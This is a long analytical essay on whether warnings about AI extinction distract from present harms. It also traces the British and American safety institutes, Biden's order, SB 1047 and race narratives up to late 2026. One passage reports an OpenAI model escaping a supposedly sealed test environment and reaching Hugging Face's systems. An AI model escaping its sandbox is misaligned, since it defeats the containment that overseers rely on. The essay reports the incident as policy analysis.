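Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people worry less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, putting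 their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting the data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The texts came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

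Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers call "capability". Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures.

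The table shows the main effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale used. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, a few of which would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards. An adjusted P below 0.05 is the usual threshold for taking an effect seriously.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
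| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
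| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point out of five. It did not make them rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, they rated it as more capable of causing immediate harm too, as affect generalisation would predict. That effect was weaker in Study 3, where it could have been due to chance.

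One result points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P value just missed the threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants, and each rated every statement rather than one per category. The fall did not recur. The published estimate and its unadjusted P value imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a very small one is still possible.

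Across all the groups in Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people were "much more worried" about present risks. That goes slightly too far, because anyone would rate a harm already in the newspapers as more likely than the end of humanity, whichever frightened them more. Hoes's wording was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussing long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". It would also be hard to accuse her of wanting this result for the sake of the people giving the warnings, since she called their fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced it.

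The experiments measured individuals after they had read headlines once, so they can't show what years of such coverage do. By 2024, even the control group had lived through a year of it. The control group also read nothing, so the experiments didn't test the critics' fear that stories about extinction will replace stories about present harms such as fraud. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and senators can hold only so many hearings.

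### The time of journalists and officials

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

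The article counts already described give the critics little support, since existential risk made up so little of the press coverage. Present harms might still have had even more coverage without the warnings. But Google searches suggest that readers did not lose interest in most of these harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings, although searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" were lower. Some of the critics also gained an audience from the dispute. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, both gained many Twitter followers around that time. Whittaker had complained that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve.

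President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. That is evidence against the charge that warnings about future AI distract officials from present harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had made this charge in a 2023 essay in Scientific American. They wrote that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that the voluntary promises companies had made to Biden that summer hinted at theoretical apocalypse rather than real threats. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had also warned in October that stressing hypothetical harms shifts "legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

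Legislators mostly wrote bills about AI's present harms, which suggests that existential risk was not crowding those harms out. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI-made content, privacy, workers' rights, interference in elections, deepfakes and transparency. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. By the end of that year it had passed nothing comparable on existential risk. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models in September 2024, within about a month of signing 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes.

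The critics' best example is the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered catastrophe-related subjects, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government said that it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or automation, which it thought existing national and international processes could handle better. That is a fair reason for a summit to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, although a government that had been distracted would probably give the same reason.

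These laws and agendas don't show what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have written more or better rules against fraud, and listing many harms in an executive order is not the same as enforcing rules against them. But several of the critics' predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, and at least one prominent sceptic of AI hype changed his mind. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, which he had given up more than a year earlier. He thought it had failed for public policy as well as for individual opinion, because people working on existential risk and people working on present harms had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

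Whether a warning about future AI distracts from present harms may depend more on how it is made than on the fact that it is made. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* allows that a warning could distract if it was very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Hinton's interviews do not fit that description, since he also talked about fake images and lost jobs. The one-sentence extinction statement comes closer because it was abstract and did not mention present harms, though it did not play them down either.

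### Money and careers

Buolamwini also feared that talk of hypothetical harms would divert "valuable resources". Grants from two of the main American funders of work on present harms give no sign of this in the first year:

| Funder | Recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over five years | $1.33m over three years |
| Ford Foundation | Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Gebru | $1.00m over three years | $1.10m over two years |
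| MacArthur Foundation | AI for the People | $0.20m over two years | $0.35m over two years |

Ford's annual support for Buolamwini's group almost quadrupled. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced that they would spend more than $200 million on efforts focused on AI's present harms, though they did not say over how long.

These grants are small and go to a few well-known organisations, and foundations take months to decide on a grant. Ford made its 2023 awards in August, perhaps too early to reflect a change in attitudes, and MacArthur may have settled its grant before the warnings began. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

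Money for work on existential risk grew. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman in 2023, guesses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people warning of doom have raised close to a billion dollars or more. That money distracted from present harms only if its donors would otherwise have funded work on discrimination or fraud. Donors who think extinction is the world's most important problem probably would not have.

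The effect on talent is even harder to trace. In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", and quoted critics who said that those involved obsessed over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others. Some of the students might otherwise have studied algorithmic bias, but others would have gone to work for OpenAI or a bank.

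### The argument returns in September 2026

The distraction argument persisted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) described existential risk as an "ideological distraction", partly on the grounds that current models were still "narrow", although breadth was their main selling point. The argument became prominent again after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. Within days, Natasha Lennard wrote in The Intercept that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" (*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, 2026).

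Marcus wrote his essay after watching Coxon on CNN. He accepts that Coxon and his former colleagues are sincere, and thinks the public benefits from knowing what people inside the companies believe. But he considers extinction by 2030 absurd, and says that constant attention to it has made AI's real harms worse. His reason, which differs from the one critics gave in 2023, is that each warning that AI will kill everyone leads venture capitalists to "toss in billions more", so a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He counts the pause letter, which he signed, among the doomers' publicity successes.

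Marcus offers no evidence that investors reacted to the warnings rather than to the products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives a simpler explanation for the years after 2022: ChatGPT drew in the money, and the faster development then caused the alarm. Even if Marcus is right about investors, this is a different harm from distraction, because a legislator could give fraud her full attention while the companies' share prices rise.

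The British science writer Philip Ball comes closer to the original complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He calls for urgent laws on fraud, sexual images of children, copyright and political deepfakes, and cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats can create a smokescreen, intentionally or not. Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical marketing. He mostly blames journalists for not pressing Coxon on television about how extinction would happen, and for not asking how another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, arrived at a risk of more than 10% within a decade.

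His most interesting example concerns blame. During a test, an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, OpenAI had poor security, and talk of a rogue machine made it seem less to blame. Gebru and colleagues made the same point in 2023, writing that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

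This version of the argument is stronger than the one about worry because it does not assume that people have a limited supply of worry or attention. A reader can be alarmed about AI and still blame the wrong party. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, made a related argument. It said that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people who do not know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. If so, exaggeration causes some present harms directly. Boasts would do this at least as readily as warnings, and probably more, since warnings of catastrophe are unlikely to persuade a hospital to buy software.

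Even then, though, it was hard to argue that the warnings had distracted the public from present harms. Just after Coxon resigned, and after three and a half years of extinction warnings, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that much of the backlash against AI had so far been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

People who warn about extinction often reply that concern about one danger from AI tends to help with the others. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing present harms as well as doomsday, since measures such as audits and oversight help against both. The Hugging Face episode supports their argument. An outside inspector who checked whether test environments were really sealed would guard against both ordinary negligence and the early stages of a loss of control, without having to choose between them.

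The overlap has limits. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to publish how they build their models, but someone who fears that terrorists or hostile states will copy a dangerous model may want that information kept secret. A legislator voting on a disclosure rule can't satisfy both, so in this case it matters whose warning she heard first.

Price replied that Nature's editors had overlooked a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can ignore it. Emergency doctors admit many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude standard for a technology that might endanger everyone. He argues that Nature's editors could not have known that the risk from AI was that low. He adds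 that existing estimates of the risk are far too high to dismiss as tiny chances that seem important only because the stakes are enormous.

This shifts the burden of proof onto those who would ignore existential risk, but it doesn't settle how much time a minister should spend on it. That depends on how likely the disaster is and whether she can reduce the risk, and Marcus and Hubinger disagree widely on both points. If Hubinger's estimate is right, an official who spends all her time on deepfakes has been distracted from existential risk.

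## Late 2023 to 2025: the safety institutes and rules governments created

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper on AI that briefly mentioned existential risk, describing it as high in impact but low in probability. In April it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant mainly to help Britain build and adopt large AI models safely and keep up with other countries. In June Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth, who had argued in the Financial Times in April for slowing a race to "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce. The government announced that it would lead "vital AI safety research", and by September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers had announced the money before the extinction statement, but they changed its purpose at the height of the publicity.

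The government had almost nobody who could do the work. In his first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth wrote that in June the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's team had over 50 years of such experience between them. By his second report, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the total was 150 years. These totals can make a small team look stronger than it is, since a dozen people can have many years of experience between them, but the team had started with three years.

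Some of the people who had issued the public warnings now had roles in government. Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, became a partner, and the new team included researchers who had worked there.

Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic" after the extinction statement, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he wanted the attending countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November largely did so, citing the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Twenty-eight countries,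 including the United States and China, and the European Union signed it, but it was not binding. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) judged that the summit's biggest celebrity draw was Sunak's interview with Elon Musk.

The summit's practical results came from side agreements. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. This was only a promise, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had yet to give the institute that access. Access improved later that year, and in November and December the British institute and its new American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

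By the end of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's annual review. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of the results, found that models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Governments had previously relied on the companies for measurements like this. But the institute could not stop a release, so a bad result mattered only if the company chose to act on it. Although the institute owed its mission partly to alarm about AI, the UK government (2025) presented the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation".

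### The American order and its reporting threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order addressed present harms and also required makers of frontier AI to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

The duty applied to any company that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, at about 2 × 10²⁵, or about a fifth of the threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed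 in tests for dangerous abilities. They did not need permission to train or release a model, and they could proceed even if it failed a test. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

Training computation is a crude measure of a model's danger, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation. It is still useful because a company knows the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

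The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month, was the first released model known to have passed 10²⁶ operations.

The US AI Safety Institute, which Vice-President Harris announced during the Bletchley summit, continued after the order ended. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Hogarth's taskforce, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute their models before release. Congress provided about $10 million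 a year, a small sum for examining products on which companies were spending billions.

### Promises at Seoul and a shared scientific report

At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would set out the threshold at which a model's risks became intolerable, how the company would check for those risks, and what it would do as a model approached the threshold. If the company could not keep the risks below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. This was a conditional version of the pause that the industry had declined in 2023, although each company would choose its own threshold and judge whether a model had crossed it.

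About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the agreed deadline in early 2025, but some of the original signatories had not. Anthropic had published one before Bletchley and OpenAI followed in December 2023, so Seoul probably did more to spread the practice to slower companies than to change what the leaders did. No government could fine a company for breaking the promise.

The Bletchley countries had also commissioned a review of the science, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covered fraud, bias and lost jobs as well as loss of control, recorded where the experts disagreed, and recommended no policies. Officials could now check which parts of the argument about extinction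 had evidence behind them, but many may not have done so, since the governments that received the report at the Paris summit the next month mostly talked about investment.

### What moved the officials

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on Biden's AI order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a November 2023 profile in Politico Magazine, recounts his meeting that spring with Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped set up. They told him that new tools would soon be able to copy a voice from three seconds of speech and instantly exploit holes in computer code. Reed said voice cloning kept him up at night. He said the White House worried about home-made bioweapons, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". He also thought Washington had failed to control social media, and he wanted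 to do better with AI.

Reed told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2023), that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake images of himself and his dog. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue, which Reed said gave him plenty more to worry about. But Biden was already alarmed, and the order was months in the making (Fortune, 2023). In June he had consulted Harris and, according to Fortune (2023), Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, so he also heard from people who campaigned on present harms.

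Reed does not give the extinction statement particular credit for the order. Demonstrations of existing products and regret about social media seem to have mattered more. His account may be incomplete, because officials rarely admit that press coverage influences them and Reed had reasons to present the order as a defence against scams, which any voter would understand.

Insiders apparently had more influence over the order's section on frontier AI. A hostile 2024 letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contained the reporting threshold. According to the letter, the order also included all six recommendations a senior RAND official made to Congress in 2023. RAND described its help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Barack Obama also helped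 with the order, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated existential risk as a priority. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows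 in key government offices, secured influence*.

Critics have treated these connections as proof that donors wrote American policy. Senator Ted Cruz claimed in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is generally critical of the network but concedes that an official's past ties to a think tank do not mean its donors dictated his opinions. Donors may also have chosen people who already held those opinions.

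The dates suggest that publicity and insiders depended on each other. Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy experts in Washington by 2019, but for several years their work had little effect on the law. After ChatGPT and the letters, the White House wanted an AI policy within months, and these experts had drafts and contacts ready. Their proposals might have stayed in think-tank reports without the publicity, but an alarmed administration might have written an order almost entirely about deepfakes if the experts hadn't been there. In Britain, it hardly makes sense to separate the people raising public alarm from the insiders. Hogarth, for example, was both a public alarmist and the prime minister's appointee.

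Companies also used their influence, both for and against oversight. In July 2023 the White House worked out voluntary commitments, including outside testing before release, with the firms that would have to keep them. In 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly told the president that even voluntary testing could turn into a licensing regime (Fortune 2026, citing Politico).

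### How much the safety field grew

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field usually come from listing known organisations and estimating how many people at each work on safety. A 2022 count of this kind found about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people working on policy and other non-technical matters. A 2025 count by the same author found 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. By these counts, the field nearly tripled in three years, and non-technical work, which governments had begun to ask for, grew fastest.

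The growth was probably slower than that. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which draws on the 2025 count, gives average growth since 2020 of 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for other staff. At those rates, the field would have had about 570 people in 2022 and roughly doubled by 2025. Part of the apparent growth therefore comes from a change in counting method, and part continues a rise that began before ChatGPT. The counts are also rough. The 2022 figure for Epoch, a small organisation, fell from ten to four after corrections, and anyone counting staff at AI companies has to decide whether making a chatbot more reliable is safety work.

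Staff numbers are even harder to estimate from interest in AI safety. Of the people who took a 2022 course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, 37% went on to work full-time in the field, so a surge in applicants would have produced a much smaller increase in researchers.

EA Crux Project puts philanthropic funding for safety research at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Comparing that with 2022 is difficult because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to the field, collapsed in the month that ChatGPT appeared. The British institute, which did not exist before 2023, reports a budget of £66 million a year, roughly three quarters of that philanthropic total. If the warnings helped to create the institute, as the taskforce's change of mission suggests, they increased the field's funding more in Britain than anywhere else.

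The number of people building AI grew faster than the number working on safety. OpenAI alone grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to more than 3,000 two years later, and most of them did not work on safety. As far as headcounts can show, publicity brought more people into safety research but did not help the field catch up.

### What governments undid

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt in the United States to turn the companies' promises into law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and protect employees who reported dangers. The state attorney general could have sued over failures that led to mass casualties or at least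 $500 million in damage.

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although AI industry leaders had asked the US Senate for regulation the year before. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Anthropic, which had first asked for changes, decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses of California's legislature passed it in August.

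Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on models' size and cost might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also said that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His argument supported a broader law at least as well as it supported no law, and the heavy lobbying makes it hard to know how much it influenced his decision. On 29 September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This made part of the voluntary commitments from Seoul binding in the state where most of those developers are based.

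By then the international summits had shifted away from safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. J. D. Vance, the new American vice-president, told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and said that governments should be suspicious when large established companies asked for safety rules. About 60 countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security, which was nearly the opposite of Vance's objection.

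Days later Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers thus kept the institute's work on catastrophic risks but cut back its work on some present harms. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Like the British institute, it continued to test models for national security risks.

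### Fragile attention or new governments?

The 2024 election explains much of the American reversal. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office. He could do this without Congress because it had never put the order into law. The repeal does not show that voters had lost interest in AI risk or that warnings about it had become less persuasive.

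This explanation works less well elsewhere. Newsom was governor throughout, and Emmanuel Macron was president of France before and after the change from safety to action. In Britain, Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Its best-known AI policy was a plan for economic growth written by Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) calls Labour's early language on AI "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential". Governments that stayed in office, and even some of the same advisers, had come to worry more about missing the economic benefits or, in Washington especially, losing to China.

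Alarm gave politicians a reason to hold a summit, but much less reason to defend a costly rule two years later against companies promising investment. Attention apparently had its most lasting effect where it changed a law or an office that already had other reasons to exist. Britain's institute had staff, an annual budget and allies in the intelligence services, and it remained useful to a government that cared mainly about security. Legislators had begun the European Union's AI Act before ChatGPT and extended it to general-purpose models during the alarm. The act began to impose duties on the makers of those models in August 2025, and it requires extra safety assessments for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

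### The institutes in late 2026

The two institutes have since grown further apart.

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | About $10 million |
| Proposed or promised money | An additional £120 million | $28 million a year in the 2027 budget request |
| Leadership | Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ | An acting director who also heads NIST |
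| Published work | Regular research and test results | Reports on models' safety stopped by August 2026 |
| Power to block a model | None | None |

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in an earlier description of itself. It tests leading models before and after release, has mobilised more than £15 million in research grants, and has priority access to national supercomputers. It also studies alignment, control, and whether a model could copy itself without permission, so its research on loss of control continued after the name change. In October 2026 it published a study which found that removing dangerous material from training data made open biological models safer, although further training could undo some of the protection.

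The American centre got its third name after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials were to leave for the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that others at the centre have been asked to report to the White House informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that politicians will soften the centre's findings, while others think that being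 closer to the president could bring it more money.

It still does some technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test by the company Scale AI to help agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry.

Officials of both parties agree that the centre is short of money. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Under its plan for the 2027 request, NIST would spend part of the increase on promoting American AI abroad and achieving "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors, so not all of it would go to safety. In June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law,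 which would make it harder for a later president to abolish (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for the British institute on 24 October, in a package that also included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The government's 2023 funding for safety research had followed predictions about future models, but this time it could also point to things models had already done.

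## 2024 to early 2026: superintelligence as a prize in a race between states

To convince a minister that superintelligence is dangerous, you first have to convince her that it would be powerful. She may then decide that nobody should build it, or that her country should build it first. According to what might be called the acceleration argument, the second response has been more common. On this view, years of warnings taught companies, and then governments, how much they could gain from superintelligence, and many of them wanted it more than they feared it. If so, even accurate publicity could do harm.

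### Did warnings help to start the companies?

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to speed up AGI, and that this might one day earn him a Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article, suggests that Altman may have been trolling Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning against that.

The joke had some history behind it. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor. Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman.

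Within a year, Altman went from warning about superhuman AI to trying to build it. Early in 2015 he wrote the blog post about its threat that Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him. NonZero Newsletter points out that OpenAI did not exist for another ten months, so he had little reason to fake the concern. On 25 May that year he emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". It would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", he wrote, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" (*OpenAI Email Archives*).

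Ordinary commercial motives don't explain this well. Altman later said it was impossible to overstate how "nonmainstream" AGI had been in 2014, when people were afraid even to talk to him about it (Fortune (2025)). A few believers could make a large difference in a field that unfashionable. But Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and already employed Hinton, and cheaper chips and bigger datasets would have improved AI without Yudkowsky. The warnings probably changed who led the field, and may have brought the first serious AGI projects forward by some years. Nobody can say how many, or whether the companies that would otherwise have led would have cared less about safety.

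### "Situational Awareness" and the call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner did more than anyone to make people see the companies' race as a matter of national survival. He worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024, after he had raised security concerns. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of online essays in which he wrote, "The AGI race has begun" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University's profile of him.

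He noted that developers were using about three times as much computing power each year, and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. If both trends continued, he thought, AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He expected this to produce superintelligence, and expected the American government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

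Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead of 20 or 30 years that the American-led coalition held in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner expects a short lead to matter so much because superintelligence would squeeze a century of military invention into less than a decade. The leading country might even find and disable its enemy's nuclear weapons. He considers China behind but able to catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories, and he concludes that "the United States must win".

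Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. He thought a close race was the worst case, because a country only two months ahead would have no time for caution, while one with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its systems safe. He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. He proposed that the United States get well ahead first and then offer China a deal.

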